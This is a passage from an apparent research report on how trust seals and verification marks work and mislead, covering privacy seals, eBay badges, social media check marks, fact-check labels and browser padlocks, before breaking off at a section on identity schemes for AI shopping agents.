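Both statements can be true without contradicting the finding. If 12% of applicants failed, the 924 certified sites would have come from about 1,050 applicants, of whom TRUSTe rejected 126. If all 126 were untrustworthy, then together with the 50 untrustworthy sites that were certified, they would make up 176 applicants, or 17% of the total. That is nearly seven times the rate among sites without the seal. TRUSTe could therefore have caught most of the bad applicants and still have certified a group that was worse than average, because so many bad sites applied. The failure rate doesn't measure how trustworthy the certified sites are,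 and those are the only ones that visitors see with a seal.

A site that had to rewrite a misleading policy probably treated its visitors better afterwards, and Edelman's comparison does not measure that improvement. But a site can improve and still be worse than most others, and a visitor deciding whether to register needs to know how it behaves now.

TRUSTe also responded about four sites that Edelman had named. It said that two had left the program and that a third had never been certified but was listed as a member because of a database error. The fourth, which made online tracking software, was certified and would have to submit that software to a new program. Removing all four from the certified group leaves 46 untrustworthy sites out of 920, or 5.0%, which is still twice the rate among uncertified sites.

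Another objection was that SiteAdvisor sometimes errs towards calling sites untrustworthy, while an accreditation program errs in the other direction. An overly strict test would raise the failure rate for both certified and uncertified sites. It would create a gap between them only if it were stricter with the kinds of site that TRUSTe certified, and the analysis of complex sites makes this less likely.

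TRUSTe has a stronger case about what it had promised, which was that certified sites follow their disclosed privacy policies and give users an informed choice. The junk mail counts show that this promise left out much of what visitors cared about, but not that any site broke it. A commenter on the post complained that TRUSTe had treated data collection through software as outside its scope in cases involving Microsoft, Apple and RealNetworks, a limit the commenter could not find anywhere on TRUSTe's website.

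### A stricter seal

BBBOnline also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, so this source of funding alone cannot explain why its members did better. Its admission process was more demanding than that of TRUSTe, which relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. BBBOnline required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and comply with about three dozen privacy rules.

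BBBOnline did not restrict email volume or software downloads either. If its members were safer, its seal was a sign of good conduct that BBBOnline never checked, probably because companies that handle complaints well also tend to behave well in other ways. The evidence that members were safer is thin. Three of the 287 were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, and the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

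BBBOnline's careful process was also slow. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the program to new applicants. It gave less scrutiny to each of the about 50,000 members of its separate reliability seal program, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than privacy program members.

Edelman proposes two ways to improve certifiers' incentives while keeping private certification. Neither depends on visitors reading the certifier's rules. Courts could hold certifiers liable for negligently approving bad sites, and regulators could publish complaints about certified sites, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines.

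### Reviews that never took place

In November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived consumers. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 the company failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the annual reviews promised on its website. After TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008, it let certified sites keep describing it as a non-profit. *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reports the FTC's observation that "seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers".

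Unlike Edelman's finding, these charges concern whether the checks took place, and they do not establish how many of the unreviewed sites had broken the rules. They also show a limit to the advice that people should find out what a seal covers. A careful visitor to TRUSTe's website would have read the false claim that it reviewed every site each year, and would have trusted some seals more because of it.

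The settlement required TRUSTe to pay $200,000 and barred it from misrepresenting its certification process or corporate status. That is less than $200 for each missed review, while a site could pay TRUSTe thousands of dollars a year. The settlement also required more detailed reports and ten years of records for TRUSTe's children's privacy program, which would make missed reviews in that program easier to detect.

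### When people stop trusting a seal

People often misunderstand what seals cover. Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why so skeptical?*, cite a study in which more than half of consumers wrongly assumed that the certifier approved of a company's business practices. Their own experiment tested how people respond to bad news about a seal or its issuer.

In the experiment, 757 American adults saw the website of an invented cloud storage service with an invented "Trusted Cloud" seal. One group saw only the website. The others, about 600 people, also read a magazine article about the seal. The article had four versions, describing the seal as either reliable or unreliable and its issuer as either credible or not. Participants then rated the seal, the issuer and the storage service.

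People who had read the wholly favourable article were less sceptical than each of the other three groups, so a single criticism was enough to reduce trust. When the article praised the seal but criticised its issuer, participants doubted the seal's reliability about as much as when the article criticised both. They apparently reasoned that a certifier without expertise or independence could not produce a reliable seal. This inference is sensible, and TRUSTe's customers might have drawn a similar one after 2014.

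Participants who mistrusted the seal's issuer also tended to mistrust the storage service displaying it, partly because they suspected the service of using the seal to manipulate them. An honest company can therefore lose trust because its certifier carelessly approved others. This part of the evidence is weaker, because Lins and colleagues randomly assigned the articles but not the beliefs people formed after reading them. Naturally suspicious people may doubt both the issuer and the service without one doubt causing the other, although the researchers adjusted for several such traits.

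Which of the four articles participants read accounted for about 9% of the variation in disbelief in the seal and 7% in mistrust of its issuer. Unlike most shoppers, the participants had just read a whole article about an unfamiliar seal. Because the service was fictional, the experiment also cannot show whether those who lost trust in it lost too much.

### What eBay's buyers learned from experience

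Shoppers can also learn what a badge is worth from the goods they receive. Since 2009, eBay has given a Top Rated Seller badge to sellers who meet certain standards, and in February 2016 it replaced most of those standards. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022) studied the change in *Designing Quality Certificates*, using eBay's internal data on 380,978 sellers.

| Area | Counted against a seller before | Counted against a seller after |
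|---|---|---|
| Overall feedback | Negative or neutral ratings | Nothing |
| Accuracy of the description | Ratings of one or two stars | Nothing |
| Buyer claims | All claims | Unresolved claims where eBay blamed the seller |
| Cancellations | Cancellations by the seller | Cancellations by the seller |
| Shipping | Ratings of one or two stars for speed | Late shipment according to tracking data |

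Under the old rules, at most 2% of a seller's transactions could have such a defect. The new limit was 0.5%, with a separate limit of 5% for late shipments.

eBay wanted to stop punishing sellers for things they could not control, such as a courier's delay. Hui and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation in which every seller does everything right but some buyers complain anyway. If 3% of buyers complain, a flawless seller with 20 orders has a 54% chance of receiving no complaints and keeping the badge. A flawless seller with 2,000 orders can expect about 60 complaints when the limit is 40, and almost never qualifies. If only 1% complain, the large seller is practically certain to qualify and the small one has an 82% chance. In both cases the badge partly reflects how demanding the customers are and how many of them there have been.

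The new criteria were fairer to sellers but left out much of what buyers care about, such as whether the item matched its description. In the journal version of the study, Hui, Jin and Liu (2025) found that buyers valued the badge more in product categories where eBay's internal measures tracked buyers' own reports more closely. Buyers in those categories were also more likely to purchase on eBay again.

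eBay did not explicitly tell buyers about the new criteria, according to Sifat and Alam's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, a summary published by the American Marketing Association in April 2026. Buyers therefore seem to have inferred the badge's meaning from their own purchases. The researchers did not directly observe how buyers learned, and the categories may differ in other ways, but the result is good evidence that experience can correct what people infer from a badge.

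People can learn from experience whom to trust more easily on eBay than they could with TRUSTe. An eBay buyer who receives the wrong item knows at once which seller sent it, but someone who gets junk email usually can't tell which of many websites passed on their address. People are therefore likely to correct mistaken trust in delivery times much faster than mistaken trust in privacy.

Putting more information elsewhere on the site would probably not have helped. Detailed ratings were already on sellers' profile pages, but fewer than 1% of buyers visited those pages. The badge was the only sign of a seller's reputation in the search results, so changing its criteria affected far more decisions than changing the profile page could have.

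### Effort moves to what the certificate measures

Sellers on eBay improved on the measures that counted towards the new badge, whose clearer criteria made it easier to do just enough to qualify. Those just below the threshold when eBay announced the criteria improved much more than those just above it, as one would expect if sellers were aiming for the badge itself.

Economists call the wider problem multitasking. A business divides its effort among several tasks, and a certificate raises the reward for the ones it measures. If the tasks compete for the same staff, the others may suffer. Before the certificate, a buyer may have been right to assume that a business that scored well on the measured tasks also did good work on the rest. The certificate can weaken or reverse that connection.

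In 2002, the federal agency that runs Medicare began publishing selected quality scores for each US nursing home. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores improved on the reported measures and deteriorated on unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had reduced the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they moved effort from unreported tasks to reported ones.

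The agency began disclosing quality in six pilot states in April 2002, seven months before the rest of the country. Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, covers those first months and compares changes in the pilot states with changes elsewhere, using data on 5,434 homes. Inspectors continued to visit homes in every state, where they checked about 190 aspects of each home and issued a citation for each aspect that fell below the minimum standard.

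The reported share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, or 22% of its average level of 4.6%. The share confined to bed also fell, while three other reported measures did not change significantly. Inspectors issued 1.2 more citations per visit, and the increase was in areas the published scores did not cover, such as residents' quality of life and the home's administration. Citations for unreported aspects of medical and personal care hardly changed, perhaps because the work that improved the published scores also helped there.

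Stricter inspectors in the pilot states could also explain the additional citations, but they would probably have found more faults in care as well. Non-profit homes reacted in much the same way as commercial ones, so profit-seeking cannot be the whole explanation. Lu does not conclude that residents were worse off overall, because the published measures may have been the ones that mattered most to their health. Even so, publication made good scores a less reliable sign of good management for families who used them that way.

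Effort can also shift over time. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that nursing homes improved in several core areas around an inspection, but nearly all of the improvement disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. The ratings still predicted which homes were better. A family could therefore use them to help choose between two homes, but would be too optimistic if it expected either home to be as good on an ordinary day as during an inspection.

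### When certification beats a seller's own claim

A seller with a good reputation may not need a certificate. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) examined 960,029 eBay listings for Pokémon trading cards, whose value depends heavily on their condition. Sellers can pay a grading company to assess a card (4% of listings), describe its condition themselves for free (33%) or make no claim.

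In the researchers' model, a card in good condition is worth V and a card in bad condition is worth nothing. Without any claim, buyers think the card has a probability π of being good, so they pay πV. A seller who falsely calls a bad card good can get the full V but loses R in future business when the buyer complains. Lying does not pay as long as

V − R < πV, or V < R ÷ (1 − π).

Below this value, buyers can believe the seller's claim. The limit is higher for sellers with better reputations because they have more to lose. Above the limit, some sellers of bad cards lie, and buyers discount the claim. The seller of a good card does better by paying a grading fee c once V exceeds (R + c) ÷ (1 − π). The next table uses the researchers' baseline of 30% for π and assumes a $20 fee.

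| Future business lost by lying | Seller's word is fully credible below | Grading pays above |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | $10 | $39 |
| $35 | $50 | $79 |

In the model, when a seller with $35 to lose describes a $60 card as good, buyers think there is an 88% chance that the claim is true.

In the listings, sellers were more likely to pay for grading when the card was valuable and less likely when their own reputation was high, which fits the main prediction. A better reputation was associated with higher prices for cards that sellers had graded themselves, but with lower prices for cards graded by an outside company. The model predicts no effect for company-graded cards, and Kido and Ohtsubo say the lower prices are hard to interpret. The data do not show how many of the sellers' own claims were true.

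The model makes certification look better than it often is, because it assumes that a bad card never passes and that every false claim is discovered. Trading cards fit these assumptions better than websites do, since a card is a single object that a grader can examine and its owner can keep unchanged. TRUSTe certified many bad businesses, and any business it certified could change its behaviour the next day.

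### Why sellers may prefer an inaccurate certificate

Edelman suggested that weak seals survive because some users are naive or slow to learn. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) describes another way sellers can gain from inaccurate certification, even when buyers know exactly how inaccurate it is.

In the model, two sellers compete on price and production costs nothing. If buyers think both products are equally good, each seller undercuts the other until the price reaches zero. If buyers value one product more, its seller can charge the difference. Suppose quality is spread evenly from $80 to $100 and both products are actually worth $90. Accurate certificates would reveal that they are equal, so neither seller could make money.

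Now suppose that both sellers get certificates that are accurate 80% of the time and otherwise show a random value. One product is correctly certified at $90, but the other is certified at $95 by mistake. Buyers know about the errors, so they value the second product at 0.8 × $95 + 0.2 × $90 = $94. Its seller can charge $4, even though both products are worth $90.

The same errors also hide real differences, which costs the better seller money. When buyers care only about average value, this second effect is stronger, and sellers as a group do better with accurate certificates. The result can reverse when buyers are loss-averse, meaning they especially dislike getting a product worse than they expected. A certificate then affects both the quality they expect and how much they fear disappointment, and an inaccurate certificate can create a larger difference in what they will pay for two products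 than an accurate one would.

Shapiro and Vu also ran laboratory markets with no certificates, with accurate certificates and with inaccurate ones. Sellers earned more with inaccurate certificates than with accurate ones for most combinations of fee and accuracy. The advantage was modest when product quality ranged from 50 to 100 and large when it ranged from 80 to 100, where competition is fiercer. Inaccurate certificates also led to the highest prices, and buyers kept the smallest share of the gains from trade.

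In the model, buyers' beliefs are right on average, so trust inflation is zero and telling buyers more about the certificate's error rate would not help. Only a more accurate certificate would help, but sellers who choose and pay the certifier may have little reason to ask for one.

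## Check marks on social media and padlocks in browsers

Social media platforms introduced the check mark to confirm who runs an account, and browsers used to show a padlock beside a web address when they had a secure connection to that domain. Privacy seals and eBay's seller badge covered at least part of a business's conduct, but neither the check mark nor the padlock indicates whether the account or site is honest. The check mark and padlock are therefore the closest precedents for schemes that tie an AI agent's identity to a domain.

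### What the check mark covered

Twitter introduced its blue check mark in 2009, after a rise in impostor accounts, and other platforms copied it. Until 2022 the mark was free but open only to "notable" accounts, such as those of celebrities, journalists and companies, and account owners had to prove their identity. The mark therefore showed both that the owner was genuine and that Twitter considered them important. After criticism for verifying racists, Twitter acknowledged in 2017 that people were reading the mark as an endorsement.

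Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and two weeks later the company began selling its check mark to anyone for $8 a month. Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024), in *I can say I’m John Travolta…but I’m not John Travolta*, tracked the rules of eight platforms through this period. Twitter and Facebook both made their check marks available to everyone, but only Facebook kept checking identity.

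| Platform and period | Who could get the mark | What the platform checked | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, before the sale | Notable accounts | Government document | Free |
| Twitter, from December 2022 | Anyone | Phone number | Monthly fee |
| Facebook, before February 2023 | Notable accounts | Government document | Free |
| Facebook, afterwards | Anyone | Government document | Monthly fee |

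Until April 2023, accounts that Twitter had verified under the old rules kept their marks, and the old and new marks looked identical in a feed. Impostors immediately took advantage. An account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly bought a mark and announced that insulin was free. Twitter took about eight hours to remove it, and by then Eli Lilly's market value had fallen by billions of dollars. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cautions that it is hard to tell how much of the fall the tweet caused.

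Xiao and colleagues also checked the status of 2.85 million accounts before and after the change. Accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies, posted conservative political content or praised Musk were disproportionately likely to gain a mark. The researchers suspect that some of the cryptocurrency accounts were exploiting people's misunderstanding of the mark. That would be adverse selection, but the data cover only what the accounts posted about, not whether they were honest.

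### What users thought it covered

In January 2023, Xiao and colleagues asked 299 American adults which of a list of possible requirements applied to Twitter's blue check. Fifty-seven per cent correctly chose payment, but 52% wrongly chose proof of identity. Many people had evidently heard that the mark was for sale without realising that Twitter no longer checked identity.

Powers and colleagues surveyed 1,600 American adults later that year and asked them to describe verification in their own words. Of those asked about Twitter, 56% mentioned payment and 25% said the platform confirmed identity. Of those asked about Facebook, 54% mentioned identity, which was correct, but only 10% knew about the fee. The press had covered Facebook's change much less.

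Powers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the drop from 52% to 25% may mean people had learned about Twitter's new rules. But people select more answers from a list than they think of unprompted. When Xiao and colleagues asked about verification in general, 61% of respondents mentioned identity in their own words and 87% selected it from a list. If the same ratio applied to Twitter, 25% in an open question would correspond to about 36% on a list, so perhaps only half to two-thirds of the drop reflects learning.

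Few people in either survey took the check mark as a guarantee of accuracy. About 7% of Xiao's respondents and about 3% of those in the later survey mentioned credibility or factual reliability. If people's stated definitions predicted their behaviour well, the check mark should hardly affect what they believe.

### Experiments with a single post

Before Twitter's verification mark was for sale, Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019) tested whether it made tweets more credible to Twitter users and others, in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* They ran experiments with 748 Americans in 2017 and 2,041 in 2018. In the larger experiment, each participant saw one invented tweet from an unfamiliar account, such as a restaurant review or a warning about coffee, soda fountains or grocery prices. About a third saw the tweet with a blue check, a third with the words "Verified account", and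 a third with neither.

The researchers asked people whether the tweet made them more or less likely to act on it, for instance by eating at the restaurant or drinking less coffee, but did not ask directly whether they believed it. With the blue check, 53.1% said they were more likely to act as the tweet suggested, compared with 51.2% without any mark (odds ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31). Applied to the 51.2%, that interval runs from about 48% to 58%, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The researchers found no effect on willingness to share the tweet either.

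Participants seemed to be judging the content. When they explained their answers, 71% mentioned what the tweet said and only 1.4% mentioned the check mark. About three-quarters could correctly define a verified account.

Neely and Witkowski, in *Social Media Authentication and Users’ Assessments of Health Information* (2024), tested whether a blue check affects how accurate people think a health post is. In August 2023, they surveyed 534 social media users in Florida using two real posts by doctors, one about COVID-19 vaccines and one about measles vaccines. They removed the blue check from the version shown to a random half of participants. For the COVID-19 post, 58% of those who saw the check were confident that the information was accurate, compared with 55% of those who did not. After adjustment for politics, trust in health officials and other characteristics, the odds ratio was 1.09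 (interval 0.75 to 1.59). The check made no significant difference to the perceived accuracy of the measles post either.

Trust in public health officials mattered far more than the check mark. People who trusted them "a lot" had 14 times the odds of believing the COVID-19 post as people who did not trust them at all. A small badge can do little to change opinions that firm. The check mark also did not confirm that the authors were doctors. By the time of the survey, Twitter, now called X, was selling it to anyone with a phone number, so participants who ignored it were probably right to do so.

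Geels, Graßl and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual lab coats*, thought earlier researchers had measured the wrong thing, because people can believe a claim without acting on it or sharing it. In August 2021 they showed 525 people in Britain one tweet each and asked how accurate, believable and authentic it was. They reused the coffee warning and the grocery price claim from the American experiment. Each tweet had an identity badge, a badge confirming that the author worked for a hospital, or no badge.

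The identity badge made the coffee warning more believable, with an estimated effect of 0.73 on a standardised scale where the researchers treated anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as no effect. For the grocery claim, the estimate was −0.03, too uncertain to show whether the badge had any effect. The coffee result suggests that the American question could miss a change in belief, since someone who believes the warning but drinks two cups a day has no reason to cut down.

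However, a second experiment by Geels and colleagues, in December 2022, did not reproduce the effect on medical posts. It used a different medical claim and an unbranded design instead of Twitter's. Among the 491 people whose answers were analysed, the estimated effect of an identity badge on the believability of a medical post was −0.24, with a range from −1.02 to 0.52. The change in design may explain the difference, but so may Twitter's having begun to sell its mark a month earlier. Together, the experiments provide little evidence that people who see a single post believe it much more because its author has an identity badge.

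### A choice between two posts

People sometimes have to decide which of two accounts to believe, especially in an emergency. Powers and colleagues showed each of their 1,600 participants two contradictory posts, only one of which came from a verified account. In one pair, two accounts claimed to be the same police department, and one reported a bomb threat that the other called false. In the other pair, two doctors disagreed about whether coffee causes a disease.

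Overall, 44% of participants thought the verified account was more likely to be right, 24% favoured the unverified one, and 32% thought it could be either. The verified account's advantage was larger for the bomb threat than for coffee, with an odds ratio of 1.56. The share favouring the verified account was almost identical whether the posts looked like Twitter's (43.8%) or Facebook's (44.0%), although only Facebook was still checking identity documents.

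The bomb threat shows how an identity check can be good evidence about a message. At most one of the accounts can belong to the police, and the real police are more likely to be right about a bomb. Let *a* be the probability that a genuine police account has the mark and *b* the probability that an impostor has it. If exactly one of the two accounts has the mark, and the two probabilities are independent, the chance that it is the genuine one is

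a(1 − b) ÷ [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

Suppose two accounts claim to be the same police department, but one is an impostor and only one has a check mark. A strict document check might give the mark to 90% of real departments and 5% of impostors, in which case the marked account has a 99% chance of being real. If anyone can buy the mark and half of each group do, the chance is 50% and the mark is useless. If impostors are more likely than police departments to buy it, people should believe the account without the mark. Even a strict check helps little when two accounts disagree about coffee, because proving that Dr Smith is Dr Smith does little to show that he is right.

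After participants chose, the researchers gave each of them one of eight invented verification policies and asked them to choose again. The policies varied in who could apply, what the platform checked and whether it charged a fee.

| Policy | Share favouring the verified account | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Notable accounts only | 80.8% | 1.80 |
| Open to anyone | 69.3% | |
| Government document | 78.0% | 1.30 |
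| Phone number or email | 72.0% | |
| Free | 76.8% | Not significant |
| Paid | 73.2% | |

Participants sensibly found the verified account more credible under stricter policies. But the type of check made a difference of only six percentage points, even though a phone number does almost nothing to prove that an account belongs to the police. Restricting the mark to well-known accounts made a larger difference. Participants may have reasoned that famous people and organisations have more to lose by lying, or simply that they matter more.

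Fewer people found the policy acceptable when the mark was paid (43%) than when it was free (64%), but charging did not make them significantly less likely to believe accounts with the mark. Believing paid accounts as much as free ones is reasonable if the fee comes on top of a sound identity check, because paying $8 does not make an account any less genuine.

### Why the results differ

The experiments put people in different situations and asked them different questions.

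| Experiment | What participants saw | What they judged | Effect of an identity mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and colleagues | One post | Whether they would act on it or share it | None found |
| Neely and Witkowski | One post at a time | Accuracy, and whether they would like, repost or follow | None found for accuracy |
| Geels and colleagues, 2021 | One post | Believability | Positive for a medical claim, unclear for groceries |
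| Geels and colleagues, 2022 | One post | Believability | Unclear |
| Powers and colleagues | Two conflicting posts | Which was right | 44% favoured the marked account, 24% the other |

Differences in the questions asked cannot explain all of the disagreement. Neely and Witkowski asked about accuracy and still found no effect, though their sample of 534 may have been too small to detect a moderate one.

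Another possibility is that people overlook the mark. In the larger American experiment, only 57% of participants could recall whether the tweet had carried one. But Vaidya and colleagues found no sign that the mark had a greater effect on people who had noticed it, and Geels and colleagues got much the same results when they looked only at people who remembered it correctly.

The better explanation is that the mark matters when people have little else to go on. Readers can judge whether a single restaurant review sounds plausible, but they can't do the same with two police accounts posting opposite messages, where the main difference is the mark. Both results can therefore be right, and neither gives the average effect of check marks on people scrolling through their feeds. Like most studies of freelance platforms, these experiments did not measure trust inflation.

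### Explaining the mark

Telling people what a mark covers improves their definitions of it, but may not stop them from reading too much into it. When Vaidya and colleagues showed participants Twitter's own description of a verified account, the share who correctly mentioned authenticity rose from 74% to 84%. The share who wrongly mentioned credibility went from 5.9% to 6.9%, a change that could easily be chance. In the smaller experiment, that share rose significantly, from 5.8% to 9.4%.

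To test whether an explanation changes what people believe, Geels and colleagues asked participants to rate a post, explained what each mark confirmed, and then asked them to rate the same post again. In the second experiment, some authors had a medical credential, shown as a badge or as a signature below the text. The posts were about medicine or cyberattacks on cars. The table gives the estimated effect on how believable the message was, compared with a post without a mark.

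| Mark and subject of the post | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity badge, medicine | −0.24 | 1.13 |
| Identity badge, cybersecurity | −0.20 | 1.21 |
| Medical badge, medicine | 0.09 | 2.01 |
| Medical badge, cybersecurity | 0.24 | 1.62 |
| Medical signature, medicine | 0.61 | 2.00 |
| Medical signature, cybersecurity | −0.32 | 0.52 |

All the estimates in the "before" column were inconclusive, and all but the last in the "after" column were conclusive. Explaining the marks made people rely on them much more, even when the author was a medical expert writing about car security. Geels and colleagues call this the virtual lab coat effect. By contrast, clients on the freelance platform Kässi and Lehdonvirta studied generally paid more for certified freelancers only when the project matched the test the freelancer had passed.

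The researchers describe both trust in verified identities and trust in irrelevant credentials as reasoning errors, which may be too harsh. Some added trust could be justified, because a person who posts under a verified name can lose their reputation, and a medical expert may be more careful than the average stranger, even about cars. But a medical badge increased trust in a cybersecurity post about four-fifths as much as in a medical post, which is harder to justify.

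In the second experiment, the gap after the explanation often arose because people lowered their ratings of posts without a mark. Once they knew that authors could be verified, they apparently became suspicious of those who weren't. That suspicion would be reasonable on a platform where most honest authors get a mark, but unfair to unmarked authors on a platform that verifies only a few.

Asking people to rate a post again straight after a lesson about badges also suggests that the badge should matter. The same thing happened in the other studies. When Vaidya and colleagues drew attention to the mark, 37% of the people who had said it had no effect on them then said it had some. In the experiment with two posts, the share favouring the verified account rose from 44% to about 75% after participants had defined verification and read a policy. Powers and colleagues attribute much of that rise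 to the prompting, so they do not treat it as an effect of the policies.

A better test would point out the badge to everyone but explain it to only half of them. If trust rose equally in both groups, drawing attention to the badge would be the cause, and the explanation would have had no effect. These studies show that a short explanation is an unreliable remedy, but without that comparison they can't show that understanding a mark makes people more gullible.

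The signature may be a more promising design. It appears below the message, so readers already know the subject when they see the author's field. In the cybersecurity post, it had no conclusive effect on the message's believability, even after the explanation. But people still trusted the post's author more, and they may have read it with unusual care because the design was new to them.

A few participants in the survey by Powers and colleagues suggested separate tiers of verification, with stricter checks for public services such as the police. More precise marks help only if people learn to tell them apart. Twitter had already introduced gold marks for businesses and grey ones for governments, but in January 2023, 80% of Xiao's respondents did not know what the gold mark meant and 87% did not know what the grey one meant.

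### Headlines without a warning

Platforms also mark content that they consider false, which can affect how people see unmarked content. After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began adding the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to some false news stories. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested how such labels affect people's views of stories without them.

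In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half of them saw the "Disputed" label on six of the false ones. The label lowered the average rating of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average ratings rose slightly for false headlines without a label, from 0.220 to 0.229, and for true headlines, from 0.530 to 0.542.

The effects were larger in the second experiment. The researchers showed 16 true and 16 false headlines to 1,568 people who sometimes share political news. They replaced the discreet label with a red "FALSE" stamp and explained how fact-checkers assigned it. One group saw no stamps, a second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines. The table shows how often people said they would consider sharing a false headline.

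| Group | False headlines with a "FALSE" stamp | False headlines without a stamp |
|---|---|---|
| No stamps | | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 13.7% | 26.9% |

When only false headlines carried stamps, 38% of participants said they thought the unstamped ones had passed a check. That fell to 16% when some true headlines were also stamped "TRUE", and people became slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than if there had been no stamps at all. The drawback was that they also became less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

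It can be reasonable to trust a headline more because it has no warning. In Dizikes's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news* (2020), David Rand, one of the researchers, calls this implied truth effect "actually perfectly rational". In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines (80%) were true, compared with 50% of all the headlines, so participants were right to trust an unstamped headline more than an average one. In the group that saw both kinds of stamp, four of the eight unstamped headlines were true, so a missing stamp carried no information.

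For a single headline, let *p* be the probability that a reader gives to its being true and *c* the share of headlines that fact-checkers examine. If they make no mistakes, and put warnings on every false headline they examine, the reader's belief after seeing no warning should be

p ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

Participants knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Someone who gave a headline a 30% chance of being true should therefore have raised that estimate to 63% when it had no stamp. On a real platform, fact-checkers might examine 2% of stories, and a missing stamp should then raise the same estimate to only 30.4%.

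Warnings can increase the overall spread of false news. In the second experiment, stamping some false headlines reduced willingness to share those headlines by 13.7 percentage points but raised willingness to share unstamped false ones by 6.4 points. If these effects stayed constant, fact-checkers would have to stamp at least 32% of false headlines for warnings to reduce total sharing. Pennycook and colleagues note that the implied truth effect may shrink when people realise that most headlines go unchecked, so the real threshold could be lower.

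### The padlock

A web certificate is a digital file that links a domain name to a cryptographic key. To get an ordinary one, the applicant only has to show control of the domain, for example by placing a file on the site. The browser can then use a protocol called HTTPS to set up an encrypted connection that outsiders can't read or alter. Browsers used the padlock to mark that connection.

A phishing site, which imitates a bank or a shop to steal passwords, passes this check legitimately. A criminal who registers a domain resembling a bank's does control that domain, so the certificate is accurate and the visitor has a secure connection to the criminal's site.

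Many people thought the padlock meant more than it did. Google redesigned the icon in 2016 after finding that users misunderstood it, but in its 2021 research only 11% of participants knew precisely what it meant. The other 89% did not necessarily think it meant a site was safe, since some may have had only a vague idea of its meaning. The FBI and other organisations had been warning people that the padlock did not mean a site was safe. Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023) quotes Google's statement that "nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS".

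Trusting the padlock may once have been reasonable. Suppose that one link in 1,000 leads to a phishing site, and that 10% of honest sites but only 1% of phishing sites have a padlock. A site with a padlock then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a phishing site. If 97% of honest sites and 95% of phishing sites have one, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000, the same as for a link picked at random. Encryption has since become nearly universal. According to SlashGear's *Why Google Chrome Is Replacing Its Unnecessary Lock Icon*, Google reported in May 2023 that 97% of its traffic was encrypted.

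Google announced in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) that Chrome would drop the padlock. From September 2023, the desktop browser instead showed a "tune" icon, which depicts sliders and opens the site's settings. In *It's been a really long time coming*, security researcher Scott Helme lists Google's reasons, including that the new icon does not imply "trustworthy". On iPhones, Chrome removed the padlock without replacing it.

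Chrome still warns users when a connection is not secure, as TechSpot notes, so it has gone from marking the sites that pass to marking the ones that fail. Marking only failures also produced the implied truth effect, but fact-checkers examine only some headlines, whereas the browser checks every connection. A user who sees no warning can therefore correctly conclude that the connection is encrypted. Removing the icon does not stop users from wrongly concluding that the site is also honest.

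### Extended validation certificates

Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue web certificates, also offered a stricter check called extended validation, which confirmed that a legally registered company ran the site. For more than a decade, browsers displayed that company's name beside the address. This should have helped against phishing, because a criminal can register a lookalike domain in minutes but would need a registered company to get a company name displayed.

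But company names are not unique. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and obtained an extended validation certificate for it. Some browsers displayed the same name for Carroll's site as for the payments company Stripe, which is registered in Delaware. The certificate authority had made no error, since a company of that name existed and controlled the site.

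The stricter check also relied on users noticing when the company name was missing. A phishing site with an ordinary certificate would show a padlock and no company name, as many honest sites did. Google's security team found that changing or removing the name did not make people more careful about entering passwords or card numbers. In 2019 Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar into a panel that users have to open.

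Xiao and colleagues compare account verification to these certificates because both are meant to prevent impersonation. Neither protects against someone who takes over a genuine account or site. Software can use the identity check more reliably than people do. A password manager with a password saved for a bank's domain will not offer to fill it in on a lookalike domain, however convincing the page looks. It relies on the certificate only for what the certificate proves, but it needs the right domain stored in advance, so it cannot make this comparison for a site the user has never visited.

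## Identity schemes and registries for AI agents

An AI agent that shops on someone's behalf often deals with sellers it has never used before, so it has no stored domain to check them against. The sellers know just as little about the agent. Technology companies, card networks and standards bodies are building schemes that let the two sides prove things to each other, mostly about identity and permission. None of these proofs measures how well an agent does its work.

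### One purchase, check by check

Suppose a woman tells her shopping agent to buy a certain printer model for at most $200. The agent finds an office supplier that sells through its own agent, gets a price and places the order. The checks described here come from several schemes, which a real purchase might combine.

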